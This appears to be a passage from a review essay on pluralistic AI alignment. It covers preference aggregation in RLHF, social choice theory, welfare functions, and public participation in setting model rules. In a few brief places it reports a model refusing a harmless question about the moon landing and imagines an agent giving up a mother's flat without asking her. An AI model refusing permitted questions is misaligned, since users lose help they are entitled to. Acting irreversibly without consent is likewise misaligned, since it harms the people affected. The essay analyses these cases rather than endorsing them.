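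An Overton-pluralistic chatbot needs to preserve the range of views, rather than a single position, when a user pushes back. If the daughter insists that her mother has to move, the chatbot can add any new facts she mentions and explain her reasons more fully, but it should not drop the case for staying at home. Steering is different because the user has chosen the perspective. If the daughter asks for the strongest argument for moving, she wants a one-sided reply and knows that she is getting one. But if she only states her opinion and the chatbot adopts it without saying so, she may mistake the reply for independent advice.

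## Combining conflicting judgments into one system

Developers can train a chatbot to list several views or to argue from whichever one the user names, but preference training still combines many raters' judgments into a single score for each answer. Because of how that score is calculated, the chatbot may end up almost always giving the answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

### How 60% becomes 98%

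In the care-home example, 60% of raters prefer answer A, which sides with the mother's wishes, and 40% prefer answer B, which sides with her safety. Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the rewards of two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), into the chance that a rater prefers the first:

P(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) ÷ [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

For this to equal 0.6, A's reward must exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model still contains the split at this point, since anyone who knows the gap can work back to 60%. The developers then train the chatbot to maximise

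average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty on it. This problem has a known solution, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The best possible chatbot gives each answer *y* with a probability proportional to

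(starting probability of *y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the result depends only on β:

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

Dividing by a β of 0.1 makes the reward gap ten times as large, and the exponential then makes A about 58 times as likely as B. Developers often use much weaker penalties. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely. The researchers stress that this imbalance is the correct solution to the problem developers set, so more computing power or better data would bring the chatbot closer to it.

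A β of 1 does not guarantee a faithful split either, because the starting model may already favour one answer. If it gives B 90% of the time, the trained chatbot gives A only 14% of the time, although most raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues consider this the main source of bias. In their experiments with two small models, the starting model often assigned nearly all the probability to one of two answers, perhaps because longer texts are less probable than shorter ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the bias to maximising reward, which the drift penalty opposes but does not remove. Each explanation fits one part of the formula. The starting probabilities carry over whatever the original model favoured, and the exponential exaggerates the majority among the raters.

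Developers could use a stronger penalty, but they would then get less of the improvement they wanted from training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that, on planning tasks, the penalty preserved variety but reduced accuracy in training.

Xiao and colleagues replace the drift penalty with a bonus for unpredictable answers. In theory, the chatbot then gives A exactly 60% of the time, regardless of the starting model's bias. Their practical version reduced the mismatch between the chatbot and the reward model by about 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, but the average length of Llama's answers more than doubled. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold become equally likely, which would give A and B 50% each. Both methods avoid the 98/2 result, but only the first weights answers by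 how many people support them. Like distributional pluralism, both leave the answer an individual user gets to chance.

### Narrowing in real models

The formula describes a perfectly trained chatbot, and real training stops well before that point. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after alignment training, using survey answers from the United States, Japan and Germany. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Gemma 7B's distance from American answers was 0.36 before alignment training and 0.52 afterwards. The distance between Japanese and American respondents was 0.26, so even before alignment training, the model's answers were less like Americans' answers than Japanese respondents' answers were.

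GPT-3 was an exception. Its distance from American answers hardly changed, and its distance from human answers on a personality test fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about this result because they could not confirm that the two versions OpenAI offered were the same model before and after training. All these models are now old, but the Spectrum Tuning experiments of 2025 found the same narrowing in newer ones. Neither study could isolate the cause, because companies combine several kinds of training before they release a model.

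In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two possible answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, leaving out all questions about work and family. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 that learned directly from the chosen answers soon picked the side they were trained towards on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family.

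That shift is unsurprising, because the training favoured only one side, but the effect on steering is more worrying. At first, the models could answer from either side when told to. As training continued, they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever side the researchers asked for. This also happened with reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, and it was worse when the drift penalty was weaker. When the models wrote answers in their own words, they still lost the ability, but later. A narrow default matters less if users can override it, so a chatbot that has lost this ability fails many more people. A daughter who asked it to reason from family duty might get individualist advice presented as if it came from family duty.

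When the models failed to give the other side's answer, it was mostly because they could no longer tell which answer belonged to which side. They rarely recognised the answer but refused to give it. After some extra training in telling the sides apart, Llama-3.1's recognition and steering both rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers largely stayed the same. The similar wording of the two tests may explain part of this recovery, but the result still suggests that developers can keep a default without losing the alternatives. The experiment does not show how much steering a commercial chatbot has lost, since companies train for many aims at once and their raters disagree.

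Dierking and colleagues also propose that developers choose a target mix of perspectives themselves and add a penalty for departing from it. In theory, the penalty changes how often each perspective appears but not how the chatbot chooses answers within each one. The resulting mix is a weighted geometric average of the target and the mix that ordinary training would produce. If ordinary training gives 98/2, the target is 60/40 and the two have equal weight, the chatbot ends up at about 90/10. The method has had only a preliminary test, in two settings with a small model.

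In practice, their method matches the target over a whole set of questions. A chatbot could therefore meet a 50/50 target by always favouring independence at work and always favouring duty at home. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* describes a similar problem with groups of people. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group would choose a particular answer. A model that reversed the two figures would match the overall 50% but be badly wrong about both groups.

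Developers may also be able to improve the match without retraining. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a model generate personas and perspectives when a question arrives, then estimates how opinion divides. On two sets of questions, this reduced the divergence from human answers by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism. However, the method estimates opinion, so someone who wants one recommendation still needs a rule for deriving it from the estimate.

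### The hidden voting rule

Preference training already combines conflicting judgments by a rule that few developers chose deliberately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture, the model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers.

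Suppose raters compare three recommendations for a mother's care: (A) stay at home with a carer, (B) try a care home for a month, or (C) move there permanently. Fifty-five percent of the raters rank them A, B, C because they put the mother's wishes first. The other 45% rank them B, C, A because they worry more about her safety.

| Recommendation | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
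|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B: trial month | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C: permanent move | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets the highest reward in the fitted reward model, about 0.53 more than A, although A would beat either of the other options in a straight vote. With equal starting probabilities and a β of 0.1, the chatbot then recommends B, the trial month, more than 99% of the time.

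The trial month may well be the best advice, since nobody ranks it last. But the developers never decided to favour compromises, and B wins only because the options included C, which had no real chance of winning because every rater prefers B to it. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have won by 55% to 45%. The result could change in the same way if a language model happened to write different answers for comparison.

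The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score, and pairs of answers chosen uniformly at random. Developers usually draw pairs from their model's outputs, so raters see its common answers more often than its rare ones. The actual ranking may therefore differ from the Borda count, but it still depends on which alternatives raters saw.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 55%. Paid raters who never meet could hardly organise this, but a campaign group whose members use a public chatbot and rate its answers might. Changing the voting rule would not remove the problem altogether. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that any rule for choosing one winner from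 three or more possible winners sometimes rewards misreporting, unless one person always decides.

Comparisons also don't record how much each answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. If 80% of users would each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% would each gain 20 points, mentioning them would raise the average benefit by 3.2 points. Users would still prefer answers that leave the grants out by four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also see an advantage in giving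 extreme preferences less weight, because catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

Their own method has the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, and developers can treat a wide range as a sign that raters may be judging the answer by different standards. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of rating scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. When the researchers instead scored each answer near the bottom of its estimated range, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This works well when low scores reflect danger. But on the care-home question, it would mark down any answer that some raters strongly disliked, and a bland answer might then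 score higher than every useful one.

### Adding up ratings

Developers who want to account for how much people gain or lose can ask for ratings instead of comparisons. They then need a welfare function, which combines people's ratings of an option into one score. Suppose the daughter, her brother and their mother rate two plans from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Daughter | Brother | Mother | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
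|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move now | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Daily carer | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5 |

The move has the higher mean because the two children gain more than their mother loses. The carer has the higher geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three ratings multiplied together, because one very low rating pulls down the product for the move. The carer also has the higher minimum, which is the rating of whoever is worst off.

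Sorensen and colleagues give a formula that covers all three, with a parameter α for how much inequality matters:

welfare = (average of rating^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The formula gives the mean at α = 0, approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1, and approaches the minimum as α grows without limit. For the two plans above, it favours the move when α is below about 0.4 and the carer when α is higher. The formula makes the moral choice explicit, but it provides no basis for choosing between an α of 0.3 and one of 0.5.

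It also assumes that people use the scale in the same way. If the mother used numbers twice as large to express the same feelings, her ratings would be 2 and 10, and the mean would favour the carer. This change wouldn't affect which plan the geometric mean favours, because doubling one person's ratings raises every plan's score by the same proportion. But the geometric mean does depend on where the scale starts. If she used a scale from 10 to 20, her ratings would be 11 and 15, and the geometric mean would favour the move. With the minimum, people can get their way by exaggerating. If the brother rated the carer at 0, he would get the move, which gives him the kind of veto a small group has under value dams and flows.

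In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, in which developers estimate a separate reward model for each group of raters and train the chatbot to raise the expected reward of whichever group does worst. They proposed it because they think a single reward function cannot represent such diverse preferences. Xiao and colleagues say this is only part of the problem, because training can distort the preferences that even a perfect reward model represents.

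If each of two groups gets a reward of 1 from its favourite answer and 0 from the other group's, MaxMin-RLHF trains the chatbot to give each answer half the time. The split is the same whether the groups make up 60% and 40% of the raters or 95% and 5%, so the minority is not ignored, but the size of the majority no longer counts. If a compromise answer gives both groups 0.7, the chatbot is trained to give that instead, because the 50/50 mix gives each group only 0.5 on average. MaxMin-RLHF is therefore most attractive when a decent compromise exists and people disagree mainly about who should make the sacrifice. It is less attractive when the smaller group is mistaken about the facts.

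### What Arrow's theorem rules out

All of these methods have counterparts in social choice theory, the study of rules for combining individual judgments into collective ones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should draw on this field when people's feedback conflicts. The argument is a good one, because developers who ignore voting theory still end up using a voting rule, and the Borda result shows how easily they can do so without noticing.

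Critics sometimes reply that social choice theory itself shows the task to be impossible. They have in mind a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that take any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce one consistent collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet three conditions at once:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
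- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, because including C changed which of A and B came first. Majority voting meets all three conditions but does not always produce a consistent ranking. If one relative ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

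Some rules are still better than others despite the theorem, and there are several ways to avoid its result. Majority voting meets all the conditions when there are only two options. It also works with more options if they can be put in a common order such that each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. The three recommendations about the care home have such an order, from staying to a trial month to a permanent move, and both groups of raters have preferences that fit it. Majority voting would then give the consistent ranking A, B, C. If a developer used the Borda count in this case, Arrow's theorem would not be a reason to accept the result.

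Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. If a developer has ratings that are comparable between people, they can take the mean. The order of any two options then does not depend on a third, and no one person dictates the result. This method assumes that people use the same scale, which is doubtful given the mother's numbers. The theorem also does not apply when no collective ranking is needed. A chatbot that presents all three recommendations, or argues for whichever one the user names, does not have to rank them for everyone.

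Someone who believes in incommensurable values may object that all such scores misrepresent the choice. Sorensen and colleagues concede that their welfare functions, like most machine learning, assume a common measure. For evaluating models, they also describe keeping the scores separate and rejecting a model only if another has at least one higher score and no lower ones. In the family's case, this rule would exclude a carer whom the mother rated at 4 and everyone else at 6, but it cannot decide between the carer in the table and the move, which is the choice the family faces.

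A family can choose the carer without believing that freedom is worth some exact amount of safety. Developers who train a chatbot on a single score have to set that amount, and the chatbot will apply it to families they have never met.

### When the system has to act

A written answer can describe both plans, but an AI agent with authority to arrange the mother's care must carry out one of them or leave things as they are, which also has consequences for her. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* accepts that combining judgments can be useful when a system must choose an action.

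Choosing actions in proportion to raters' opinions would be a poor substitute. An agent that moved 40% of mothers because 40% of raters favoured moving would reflect the raters accurately, but chance would decide which mothers lost their homes. An agent also takes many steps, and if it followed a different perspective at each one, it could hire a carer on Monday and give up the lease on the mother's flat on Tuesday. And while the daughter can ignore bad advice, her mother may not learn of the agent's decision until she is being moved out.

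In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) want developers to specify how an agent handles conflicts between perspectives at every stage of its work, including when it uses tools and when it hands a decision back to a person. They build the perspectives around roles, such as doctor or patient advocate, each with duties, permitted sources of evidence, limits on its authority and conditions for referring the matter to someone else. The roles respond to one another's arguments, and the agent then applies an explicit coordination rule and records how it reached the result.

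Their example is a scheduling assistant for patients. A patient with worsening chronic pain has a specialist appointment in six weeks and cannot afford more time off work. She asks whether to wait or try to be seen sooner. A clinical role argues that worsening symptoms justify a new assessment, a patient's advocate points out the cost of extra visits, and an institutional role argues for reserving urgent appointments for patients who meet the criteria. Under the coordination rule, clinical risk can take priority when there are signs of potential harm. The patient's burdens then influence the choice among the acceptable options, which the clinic's policies limit. The assistant might advise her to contact the clinic for reassessment and help her do so with as little disruption to her work as possible.

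This rule avoids some of the trouble with welfare functions because it ranks the considerations instead of converting pain into lost wages. But someone has to decide how much risk triggers the priority. If any risk is enough, the patient's finances will hardly ever matter. In the care-home case, a rule that put the danger of falls first would require moving the mother, while one that treated a competent adult's refusal as a limit would leave her at home. Either rule could decide the outcome no matter how well the roles debated.

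Ratto and colleagues propose a design but report no experiments. Their example ends in advice, so it does not show how the rule would work when an agent spends money or cancels a lease. The roles may also be less independent than they look if one language model plays all of them. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, one-sided training left models unable to tell which answer belonged to the other side. If such a model played the patients' advocate, it might argue the doctor's case, and the record would then show an agreement that no real advocate had reached. Developers could check for this by asking real patients' advocates to read the records.

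It is usually better to consult the affected person than to simulate her. An agent would only have to ask before taking steps that are hard to reverse. It could compare care homes and book visits on its own, but would stop before giving up the mother's flat. It would also have to ask the right person. The daughter set up the agent and will answer its messages, but her mother is the one who would lose her home. Designers who treat the daughter's approval as sufficient have already decided whose judgment counts.

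## Who decides whose values count

An agent that must ask the mother before giving up her flat leaves that decision to her. But she has no say in what the agent treats as a danger, which facts about her it records, or when it must ask. A few employees of one company may make all of these choices, even when the system takes many people's values into account.

Mushkani separates outcome pluralism from procedural pluralism. Outcome pluralism concerns what a system produces, such as the range of views in its answers, and includes Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Procedural pluralism concerns authority, meaning whether the people a system affects can influence how developers define the problem, which categories and evidence they use, how they combine judgments and when they must revise the result.

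### Categories that nobody affected can contest

Suppose a chatbot for families labels each parent "safe at home" or "at risk", based on age, falls and whether the parent lives alone. It then sets out four views about what children owe a parent at risk. The answer could satisfy the definition of Overton pluralism, but a mother labelled "at risk" might reject the label on which all four views depend. She has fallen twice and accepts the danger so that she can live in her own home. She fears losing her neighbours, which the chatbot's labels don't cover.

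Mushkani calls this "ontological flattening". An ontology, in this sense, is a system's working assumptions about what exists, what people can measure and what counts as evidence. Every program has to simplify, so Mushkani gives four conditions that distinguish flattening from ordinary simplification:

- People contest the original concept, or its meaning depends on its setting or history.
- The system turns the concept into a restricted category, a measure or a rule for combining judgments.
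- Disagreement, uncertainty and abstentions disappear, or developers treat them as noise.
- The people affected have no real standing to contest or change the category, either before or after the system is in use.

On this account, simplification is acceptable if developers limit what the system is for, give their reasons, record alternatives and dissent, and let affected people appeal or ask for changes. The chatbot could keep its label if the mother could see it, add her objection, and get a reply from someone who can change the label.

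Mushkani's examples include a model that rates how inclusive city streets are. The researchers interviewed 28 people and had 12 people rate 60 places on 20 streets. The trained model then rated about 45,000 street images. Participants connected inclusivity with acceptance, belonging, accessibility and safety. An image mainly shows how a street looks, so the model can shift the concept towards visible attractiveness. A map of its ratings could also stigmatise a neighbourhood. Mushkani recommends prohibiting punitive uses of such maps and letting community partners decide whether to publish or revise them.

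The four conditions give critics specific flaws to look for, such as a missing "not applicable" option. They are less useful for judging whether a category is good, because a crude label could escape the charge if people can appeal it, even if few have the time. The examples also come from Mushkani's own projects, and Mushkani concedes that there is no evidence yet that such audits improve systems.

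Participants can have different degrees of authority. Consultation only lets them give their views, while co-design gives them influence over categories or procedures. Delegated authority gives them a defined right to make certain decisions, and a veto lets them stop a release under stated conditions. A right of appeal obliges a named person to respond to objections, and binding review delays a decision until an agreed procedure is complete. Four large projects have asked the public what language models should be like, and they mostly offered consultation.

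### Whose ratings count

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described themselves and the behaviour they wanted from language models, then talked with models about subjects of their choice, including some that were controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

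The 8,011 conversations showed that the choice of raters affects which model ranks highest. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. These models are now old, but a developer who collects ratings in only one region today could still get a ranking that doesn't hold in others.

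Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. The American sample as a whole tended to be less satisfied when 100 American men chose than when a representative 100 did. When 100 white Americans chose, the whole sample appeared to do slightly better, but its non-white members did worse, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of coming first when a participant compared it with three others, compared with 25% if participants picked at random. This counts against looking for one model that suits everybody, though some of the variation came from what people happened to ask.

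PRISM produced a public dataset but did not itself change any company's model. Participants chose the topics and their ratings, but developers could decide whether to use the data. Kirk and colleagues admit that participation "remains thin", because the people whose feedback makes these systems work do not usually share in the profits.

### Who writes the options

PRISM's participants could rate only what the models wrote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, found that this is a serious restriction. The study surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants saw four possible answers to each everyday request and chose the one they preferred. The researchers had selected three of the four to represent opposite values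 and a balance between them.

The values came from two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression and autonomy. People in every country varied widely on both. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Russo and colleagues similarly found that models appeal to autonomy far more often than Reddit commenters do.

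A grieving user who wants a reply that draws on her faith cannot choose one if all four replies are secular, just as the Montreal raters could not choose a usable ramp when neither image had one. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four independently generated answers included a traditional one. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%, even without mentioning tradition. Standard training methods learned people's differing preferences much better from these answers than from PRISM's, which came from 21 models.

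The researchers used this technique to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words, so the data include some of the reasons that comparisons usually leave out.

Participants in the survey had more to choose from, but the researchers still picked the two dimensions and decided which answers represented them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions do not cover all human values. The choice is reasonable for their purpose, which was to show that existing data fail even on broad, well-known differences, but it would be harder to defend as a complete account of what people want from a chatbot. As with PRISM, the immediate product was a dataset, and its contributors gained no right to decide how developers use it.

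### A constitution from the public

Participants had more influence over the wording in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model compares answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the choices of anonymous raters.

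For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) invited 1,002 American adults to write rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The sample was representative in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on the online platform Polis. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive suggestions and rules they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

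A simple majority vote would have let the larger side decide everything. Instead, the researchers used an algorithm that divided participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and they scored each statement as follows:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 90% of A and 30% of B support a statement. The statement has 70% support overall but scores only 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3). The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed slightly more than 85% in each.

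The rule protects groups that the algorithm detects, which may not include every group that needs protection. If disabled people made up 5% of each group and all rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.90. The rule can also block a safeguard for a small group if one of the large groups dislikes it.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's but put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other model at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused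 to answer.

The public model's answers to political survey questions were less like those of Americans, by two to three percentage points in every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public's principles about impartiality, which probably made the model decline more often to give an opinion. The weaker match with public opinion isn't necessarily a failure of the public process, because people with strong political views may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

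The researchers kept many decisions for themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles, and reworded the winning statements as instructions for training. They also left the model to handle conflicts between principles. This last decision matters most for contested questions. The daughter and the mother could both vote for "AI should be respectful" and still disagree about whether the chatbot should help with a letter urging the mother to move. The low disagreement that Huang and colleagues report may partly reflect how general the statements were.

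It is also uncertain how closely the model followed the public's rules, because Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained this way follows specific principles in its constitution. Even someone whose rule was adopted could not easily check whether it had affected the chatbot.

### Public comment on a company's rules

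OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use public views to revise the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI gave them requests on sensitive subjects with four possible answers to each, and they ranked the answers and explained their choices without reviewing the rules themselves.

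A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted rules that OpenAI calls underspecified. The model had also learned from human preference data in earlier training, so some of the agreement may come from that rather than from the rules.

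Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of these, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

Some of OpenAI's reasons for keeping control were good. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little chance to consider whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. But OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which objections to its own rules were sound. It was more open about this than it had to be, and it lists legitimacy among the exercise's limitations. Its participants came closer than PRISM's to changing a widely used product,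 but they had no right to a reply if the company rejected their views.

### The argument that alignment is a matter of governance

In LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, such questions of authority are central to alignment. LaCroix starts from the principal–agent problem in economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager, and things can go wrong because the agent has different aims or knows things the principal does not. He argues that misalignment in AI can arise along three axes:

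- **Objectives.** The goal that developers give the system is a poor substitute for what they want.
- **Information.** People cannot observe, understand or verify what the system is doing.
- **Principals.** Those who build, use or are affected by the system want different things, and it serves some at the expense of others.

He uses predictive policing to show how the axes interact. A police force wants to reduce crime, but it can't observe future crime, so its software learns from past arrests, which depend partly on where officers patrolled. The software sends more officers to heavily policed areas, where they make more arrests, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. Residents suffer the consequences but are the least able to correct the system.

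Fixing a problem on one axis may not help with the others and can make them worse. For example, including more groups' aims makes a system's objective harder to specify. LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect a wider range of people. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was comparatively easy to align because its goal was narrow and few people had a direct stake in it. He concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance rather than engineering alone, and that institutions must keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices.

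Part of this follows from the three axes. If the mother and daughter want incompatible things, no improvement in training will settle whose wishes should prevail, so somebody needs the authority to decide. But the axes do not establish LaCroix's further claim that alignment is "primarily socio-political". A regulator can require chatbots to respect a competent adult's refusal to move, but engineers still have to find a way to train them to do so.

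The information axis has a similar mixture of causes. LaCroix is right that secrecy and commercial incentives keep people ignorant, and a law could make companies open their records to auditors. But he also says that developers struggle to interpret large neural networks, and an auditor with full access would face the same difficulty. He adds that a system with a perfectly specified objective can fail to be aligned because nobody can verify its outputs. It seems clearer to say that such a system may be aligned but nobody has good reason to trust it. If the mother's chatbot already respects her wishes, its developer needs to provide evidence of this, not retrain it.

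LaCroix further claims that, for sufficiently complex objectives, the degree of misalignment cannot be measured, even in principle. He argues that developers could use a reliable measure of misalignment to design a better objective. At most, this shows that nobody has a complete measure. Testers can still find particular failures, such as advice that stays the same whatever the mother wants. Governance depends on such tests, because an institution that could not recognise an improvement would not know which changes to order.

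He also considers the view that people who disagree about values could agree on a fair procedure for choosing them. He replies that even a fair procedure can produce a badly specified objective or a system that nobody understands. This is true, but the same objection applies to relying on any institution without good engineering. His argument supports the more limited conclusion that governance is indispensable where people's aims conflict, and is a larger part of aligning a general chatbot than of aligning AlphaFold.

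### Acting on misalignment during use

Users could also have some authority while using a system, instead of giving opinions before its release. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues explored this in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) with 12 researchers who used language models as research assistants. Participants received a diary two weeks before a workshop and recorded times when a response did not fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours each, they discussed what had been at stake and designed ways to respond.

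Many entries described ordinary faults such as invented sources, but others involved values. One participant asked broadly for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another asked how to protect research participants who became distressed. The chatbot suggested that leaving out people in a mental health crisis would conflict with her commitment to studying lived experience. Asking for general feedback on "fairness" or "safety" might not have revealed either problem.

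Participants usually responded by rewriting their requests. In the workshops, they proposed a map showing which parts of the world an answer drew on, a compass for shifting its geographical focus, and sliders for trading one value against another. They also wanted help deciding when not to use the model. One proposed daily limits on use, and another proposed a guide that would warn users when the model was unlikely to be helpful. Arzberger and colleagues treat not using the model as a legitimate choice, although interface designers might see it as a failure.

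The study is useful for finding ideas but gives little evidence of how common these wishes are, since the researchers recruited all 12 people through their academic networks. Nobody built the proposed controls, and participants often struggled to turn a value into a feature. A slider between reliability and sustainability would also require someone to define both and decide what each position does, which again raises Mushkani's question about who controls the categories.

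Such controls can also leave users doing work that is the developer's responsibility. One participant said she knew no tricks for writing better requests and "wasn't really interested to learn". Arzberger and colleagues want participation to be optional and insist that developers remain responsible for harmful defaults. Even willing users can represent only themselves, so sliders on the daughter's screen would give her mother no control.

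### Consultation without power

Critics of participatory AI object that consultation can be a token gesture. In Mushkani's summary, this happens when organisers consult communities after the core decisions are fixed. A company can then claim public support for choices the public could not have changed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is investing in mechanisms such as collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of AI. The collective alignment exercise is weak support for such a large claim, because 1,000 people ranked answers but employees decided what to do with the rankings.

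Consultation is also cheap compared with giving up control. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £16,000 for all 1,500. The study had many other costs, but a large company could easily afford to consult a similar number of people and ignore most of what they said.

Consultation can still be useful despite this criticism. The public constitution changed a model's behaviour, and PRISM showed that some groups would lose out if others chose for them. Such results can help a well-meaning developer and give outsiders evidence to use against a careless one. But they only justify a developer in claiming to have listened to the public, not in claiming that the public made the decision.

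One reply is to make the process binding. Mushkani reports that Ovadya and colleagues (2025) distinguish advice from processes that bind an organisation, allow people to initiate decisions, or govern how decisions are made. A company could promise to adopt every public principle that passes an agreed threshold, and let an independent panel judge any exceptions. Participants would then know what their votes could achieve. Before the vote, the company would also have to settle how to handle conflicts between principles. Otherwise it could adopt a principle and then interpret it in a way that leaves it with no effect.

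Participants with more authority need more time and knowledge. Ranking four answers takes a few minutes, but deciding whether to veto a release requires understanding the tests, the likely harms and the consequences of delay. Mushkani warns about unpaid work, inaccessible meetings and communities worn out by repeated consultation, and recommends pay, translation and a limited set of decisions. These measures are sensible, but people with time to spare will probably still be overrepresented. Choosing participants at random from the people affected and giving them paid leave from work might reduce this problem, but would cost more.

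The public may also choose badly, and a binding vote would turn its mistakes into rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule. Requiring support from both groups softens this, but two groups can share a prejudice. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences may conflict with their own interests, for example when they want a model to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them.

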